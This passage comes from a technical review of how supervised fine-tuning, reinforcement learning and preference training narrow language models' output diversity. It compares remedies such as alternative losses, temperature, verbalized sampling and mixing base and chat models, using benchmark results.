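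|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.3 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| SFT with cross-entropy | 24.5 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| SFT with focal loss | 15.9 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| SFT with GEM | 13.2 | 4.6 | 27.0 | 4.1 |
| SFT with TOFU | 11.9 | 4.6 | 21.3 | 4.1 |

Ordinary SFT doubled the overlap on stories and tripled it on short prompts. TOFU avoided all of the increase on stories and about three quarters of it on short prompts, with slightly lower quality. Other models followed the same pattern, except that Qwen3 8B already had high overlap on stories before this fine-tuning, probably because of its earlier post-training. TOFU also gave the most distinct answers on *NoveltyBench*, which measures differences in meaning rather than shared words. Another loss, λ-PR, cut overlap much further but lowered OLMo 2's quality scores to 3.0 and 2.3.

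On mathematics, TOFU raised the chance that at least one of several samples was correct more than it raised the accuracy of a single sample. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MinervaMath, the share of problems solved at least once rose from 30.9% with cross-entropy to 38.6% with TOFU, while average accuracy fell from 15.1% to 14.7%.

Ordinary SFT sampled at a higher temperature may provide some of TOFU's benefit without a new loss. Suppose β is 0.5, and one name appears in 91% of the examples and nine others in 1% each. A model that perfectly fit the sharpened cross-entropy alone would give the common name a probability of 0.51, as would a perfectly fitted SFT model at a temperature of 2. Klypa and Cherednichenko point out that real fine-tuning stops before it reaches a perfect fit, so the two models can differ in practice. A comparison with ordinary SFT at higher temperatures, matched for quality,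 would show by how much.

The results also fit the account of ignorance and forgetting without proving it. Focal loss and GEM each increased variety, as the account predicts, but both make a model less confident in general, which could increase variety even if the account is wrong. It is unknown how these models would change under later reinforcement learning.

### When fine-tuning corrects the spread

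Skobelev and colleagues dispute that SFT inherently reduces diversity, because training on enough human examples brought their chat models close to the human level. They divide the model's collision probability by that of humans, so a ratio of 1 matches the human level.

SFT on few examples could reduce diversity. Each example was one person's answer to one question, with a description of the person's demographic group in the prompt. Qwen3.5-2B began with a ratio of 0.99 on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults. Small fine-tuning sets raised the ratio to as much as 2.22, where the effective number of answers was less than half the human level. Beyond about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for all twelve combinations of four models and three surveys.

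The match also held for people whose answers were not in the training data, with median ratios between 1.01 and 1.08. Fine-tuning also brought the models closer to people in which answers they favoured. Before fine-tuning, matching the human distribution on a typical question would have required moving 32% to 76% of the model's probability to other answers, depending on the model and survey. After fine-tuning on the full training data, it would have required moving only 6% to 11%.

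To find the cause of the early narrowing, Skobelev and colleagues trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. In one set-up, the models began with most of their probability on a few common tokens. After training on 500 sequences, two draws from a model matched about 4.5 times as often as two draws from the language itself. Random differences between training runs accounted for most of the excess matches. Where overlap between the models' errors and the language's common tokens contributed, it explained at most 31% of the excess.

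For code, the two Qwen models started out more varied than people and the two Gemma models less varied, and training moved both pairs closer to the human level. The score covers only programs that a Python parser could read, but the improvement remained in a comparison of the same problems before and after training.

These results are compatible with the losses of diversity in Olmo 3 and in the TOFU experiments because the examples differ. The surveys supplied many people's answers to each question, while the Think model's examples came from two teacher models. Survey questions also list only a few possible answers, so a few thousand examples can cover them well. Story prompts have far more possible answers and would probably need many more examples.

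More data wouldn't necessarily reverse the loss of diversity from preference training. Skobelev and colleagues separate the error caused by limited data, which can shrink as the data grow, from the gap between the human distribution and the best model the training objective allows. If that model's outputs are less diverse than people's, more preference data can't close the gap.

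## Whether repeated sampling can recover the lost variety

Post-training makes many good answers less likely, but a user who draws enough samples may still find them. How much this helps depends on how a model's failures are distributed across problems. With ten samples per problem, a model that has a 50% chance on every problem finds a correct answer 99.9% of the time, while a model that always solves the same half of the problems still solves only 50% of them.

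To benefit from repeated sampling, a user also needs a way to pick out a good answer. A program can test code and a reader can choose among ten stories, but a user who can't check a calculation gains less from having one right answer among ten.

### Base models overtake trained ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The mathematics tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, trained without supervised fine-tuning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but on every benchmark the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same for code and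 for problems that include pictures.

A base model could win this comparison by guessing, since the answer to a mathematics problem is often a short number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems, those a model solved in less than 5% of attempts. Each model had solved 25 such problems. The base model produced at least one correctly reasoned solution for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23.

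After training, more problems had a success rate near 100%, but more also had a rate of zero. On the AIME 2024 competition, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this check covered only two problems.

Lower randomness explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a KL penalty of 0.001 left accuracy on one attempt about the same but made pass@128 much lower. In theory, the optimum with such a penalty never has a lower pass@k than the reference model, so these training runs must have ended far from that optimum.

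### Problems gained and problems lost

Several replies dispute the claim that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that training promotes correct reasoning and proposes a version of pass@k that checks the reasoning as well as the final answer. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes another reply from the ProRL project, whose developers argue that earlier experiments covered too few kinds of task and stopped training before the model could discover anything new.

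*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems instead of total pass@256. The researchers took problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts and retested them throughout training. Some became solvable, including some from a benchmark that wasn't used in training. But even more problems that had been solvable no longer were, so the gains didn't show up in total pass@256.

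Chance alone would produce some of this movement. A problem that a model solves in 0.1% of attempts has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts and a 23% chance of being solved in the next 256, even if the model hasn't changed. A second experiment avoids this difficulty by comparing totals. When the researchers updated the model only on problems that none of eight samples had solved, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

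*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) gives a similar explanation. Training mostly improves performance on problems that are already easy for the model. The model can also learn to solve hard problems, but it forgets some easier ones in the process. It forgets little on unfamiliar kinds of problem, so pass@k can rise there. Zhao and colleagues' results fit this account, since reinforcement learning on GSM8K slightly lowered pass@64 on GSM8K but raised it on AIME.

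### Reinforcement learning that protects variety

Standard reinforcement learning also makes correct solutions more alike. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compares correct answers from a Qwen2.5 Instruct model before and after GRPO. The average embedding distance among correct answers fell by 27% to 50% on six mathematics benchmarks after training.

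Some newer training objectives are meant to prevent this. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) encourages a model to spread its probability evenly over correct answers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had a pass@64 on AIME 2024 up to 10 points higher than with competing training methods, though it may not have outscored the starting model. *SPS* (2026) measures variety more directly. Solutions from its trained model were less alike than those from either the base model or a GRPO model.

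*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes how much each problem counts. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average chance of success, s, while this method aims to maximise the average of ln s. The gradient becomes:

∇ ln s = ∇s / s

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time therefore counts 50 times as much as one it solves half the time. The same gradient is the sum, over every k, of the gradient of pass@k divided by k. At every k tested, this method beat one that optimises pass@k directly.

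### Supervised fine-tuning and overconfidence

SFT can cause the same tradeoff between success on one attempt and success over many. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) trained the Llama 3 8B base model on 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The model had to give the answer without any reasoning. They tested it on 500 other problems after each pass through the data.

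| Passes | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4,000 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

They attribute the decline to overconfidence. The model put more and more probability on its top answer to each problem, and most of those answers were wrong. Suppose a test has two problems. Model A always solves the first and never the second, while model B solves each 10% of the time. With one attempt per problem, model A solves 50% of the test on average and model B solves 10%, but with seven or more attempts, model B solves more on average.

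Chen and colleagues' remedy is a loss that counts how likely the model is to produce the training answer at least once in N samples. If p is the answer's probability, the loss is:

Loss = −ln(1 − (1 − p)^N)

At N = 1, this loss is ordinary cross-entropy. At N = 256, an answer with a probability of 0.001 has 88% of its usual influence on training, one at 0.01 has 21%, and one at 0.05 has almost none. Training therefore stops raising an answer's probability once 256 samples would very probably include it. The best N was close to the number of samples allowed in the test, and no single N was best for every number of samples.

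The effect was smaller when the model wrote out its reasoning. After five training passes, ordinary training gave a pass@1 of 9.9% and a pass@64 of 60.9%. A version of the new loss with N = 64 gave a pass@1 of 7.8% and a pass@64 of 64.3%.

Luck may explain part of the high scores in the first experiment, because a model that guesses thousands of times will get some short answers right. Formal proofs are a stricter test, since a program checks every step. Chen and colleagues applied the loss to each proof step, and the improvement was smaller. On the MiniF2F benchmark, the success rate within about 4,000 attempts rose from 37.4% to at most 39.5%. Pooling the attempts of five models trained with different values of N helped more, raising the rate to 43.6%, while the ordinary model reached only 39.5% with the same total number of attempts.

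### Raising the temperature

Changing the loss requires retraining, so users who want more variety usually start with temperature. Verine and colleagues tested how much raising it helps on difficult programming problems. They measured recall, or how much of the range of good answers a model covers, by the gain from pass@1 to pass@100. As they raised the temperature of Llama 3.1 models from 0.2 to 2, recall improved little or not at all before it fell. Results for stories were similar.

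The main obstacle is that a higher temperature lets in many unsuitable tokens. By one estimate, 90% of the probability at a typical point in a program belongs to about 0.03% of the vocabulary, compared with about 4% of the vocabulary in stories.

One proposal is to train for recall first and then lower the temperature if the output is too erratic. One loss designed for this multiplies each cross-entropy update by p^(−0.4), where p is the probability of the actual token, so a token at 0.01 counts about six times as much as one at 0.9. For stories from a one-billion-parameter OLMo model, this raised recall from 8.9 to 11.9 but lowered precision, the share of plausible output, from 81.4 to 54.2. Another loss, λ-PR, raised recall to 12.6 and barely lowered precision. On a Llama model, however, it raised recall from 4.4 to 26.9 and lowered precision from 83.3 to 57.1. Training with the new losses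 was also sometimes less stable than with cross-entropy.

*The Price of Format* reports that chat models' output stays narrow even at high temperatures. Users of some of the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, can't change the temperature.

### Asking for several answers at once

Changing the prompt also works on closed models. In verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed alongside their work on typicality bias, the user asks the model for five answers and a probability for each. The user can also ask for only answers with a probability below a threshold such as 0.10. The model writes these probabilities as text, and they are not the probabilities it samples from.

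In tests on poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling increased semantic diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of ordinary prompting. The researchers also followed a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model through post-training. The base model's diversity score for poems was 45.4%. After DPO, the score was 10.8% with ordinary prompts, or 24% of the base level, and about 30% with verbalized sampling, or 67% of the base level. A different prompt could therefore recover much of the variety that seemed lost.

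Asking for several answers may matter more than asking for probabilities. Human raters scored the variety of pairs of answers from 1 to 4. For jokes, the average was 1.83 with ordinary prompts, 2.93 with prompts that asked for a list, and 3.01 with verbalized sampling, which also asks for probabilities. For stories, asking for a list raised the average only from 2.74 to 2.76, while verbalized sampling raised it to 3.06.

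*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that verbalized sampling is no better than asking a model to list all the answers it can. The table shows coverage of the valid answers to simple questions when the model could give up to 100 answers.

| | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List all answers | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| List all answers with probabilities | 93.8% | 87.2% |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 89.3% | 77.6% |

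The request in the original prompt appears in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. That placement probably explains most of the original prompt's low score with GPT-4o, because a plain request for a list scored only 76.3% when placed there. Adding probabilities helped in three of the four comparisons and hurt in the fourth.

Longer lists can lower quality. Zhang and colleagues found that both lists and basic verbalized sampling made creative writing somewhat worse. Larger models lost less quality than smaller ones and gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety. The extra variety was useful in at least one practical test, in which the researchers had two models write 1,000 mathematics problems and trained smaller models on them. The smaller models' average accuracy was 32.8% without this training, 30.6% after training on problems from ordinary prompts,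 and 36.1% after training on problems from verbalized sampling.

### Drawing on the base model

A more direct approach is to let the base model influence each token. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, call their version conformative decoding. The chat model first discards unlikely tokens with top-p sampling. The method then scores each remaining token by mixing the two models' log-probabilities:

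score = γ · ln p(chat) + (1 − γ) · ln p(base)

Suppose the chat model gives one name a probability of 0.91 and nine others 0.01 each, while the base model gives all ten 0.1. Top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps the chat model's top name and four others. At γ = 0.5, the mixture lowers the top name's share from 0.96 to 0.70 and gives the other four about 0.07 each. The remaining five names stay excluded, whatever probability the base model gives them.

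Peeperkorn and colleagues tested five chat models on 53 story ideas, with 50 stories for each. Variety among stories for the same idea rose modestly in four of the models, but not in Llama 3.1 8B, which had lost the least variety. Quality held steady in the tests. They state that a higher γ would increase diversity, but in their formula a higher γ gives more weight to the chat model, so it should reduce diversity.

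In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) switch between the models instead of mixing them. In their best version, the base model writes a word when its prediction of the next word is uncertain, and the chat model writes punctuation, formatting and the more predictable words. Most of the switching happens early in an answer, where there are more ways to continue.

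On requests from real users, the Llama 3 8B base model gave 8.1 different answers out of ten, with an average quality score of 1.3, while the chat version gave 2.6 different answers, with a score of 7.6. Switching between the two models did 21.3% better on a combined measure of diversity and quality than the strongest alternative that needs no retraining. Human raters found its sets of answers more varied than the chat model's in 79% of comparisons on *NoveltyBench* and 64% on user requests, although they often disagreed with each other about variety. They also rated its quality higher. Switching between two chat models gained very little, which suggests that the variety came from the base model.

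The improvement is still limited. On the prompts from *Artificial Hivemind*, with a 70-billion-parameter model, 15% of pairs of answers had a similarity below 0.6, up from 8% with the better of two standard sampling methods at equal quality. This threshold is strict because answers that express different ideas often score about 0.7. When Wang and colleagues favoured the base model too strongly, answers tended to stop early. Both methods also need access to the base model, which developers of closed models rarely provide.

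### Improbable answers and absent ones

Karouzos and colleagues switched off the Olmo 3 models' reasoning and concluded that post-training builds the sameness into the weights. The loss may still not be permanent, because the same weights give a different distribution for every prompt. In *NoveltyBench*, chat models gave much more varied answers when they could see their earlier ones. Springer and colleagues' models kept their range of story subjects but used it only when they wrote topic tags first. *PRISM* (2026) builds on this idea by training a model to respond to a control over variety, and reports that the model's samples stay varied during later reinforcement learning.

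Without such a change, recovering an answer depends on how improbable it has become. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts and post-training lowers this to 0.01%. In 256 attempts, the base model has a 72% chance of solving it at least once, and the trained model has a 2.5% chance. The trained model can still produce the solution, but it would need about 12,800 attempts to match the base model, and few users would pay for that many.

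Top-p sampling can reduce an improbable answer's probability to zero, so that no number of samples will recover it. Yue and colleagues used a top-p of 0.95 for both models. Some solutions that the trained models seemed to have lost may therefore only have fallen below the cutoff, and a comparison without it could show how many.

Repeated sampling can't recover answers that the base model never learned to give. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same limit because it learns from the model's own samples. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites the argument that reinforcement learning can't strengthen an answer with zero probability. In practice, the same is true of an answer too rare to appear in any sample. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes having a teacher model give a little guidance on problems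 the student model never solves alone, so that some attempts succeed. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also names search and distillation (training on another model's output) as ways to add solutions.

In Yue and colleagues' tests, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved clearly more problems than the base model, whether it had one attempt or many. But solving more problems doesn't make the answers to each one more varied. In Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning on other models' reasoning made answers to the same problem much more alike.
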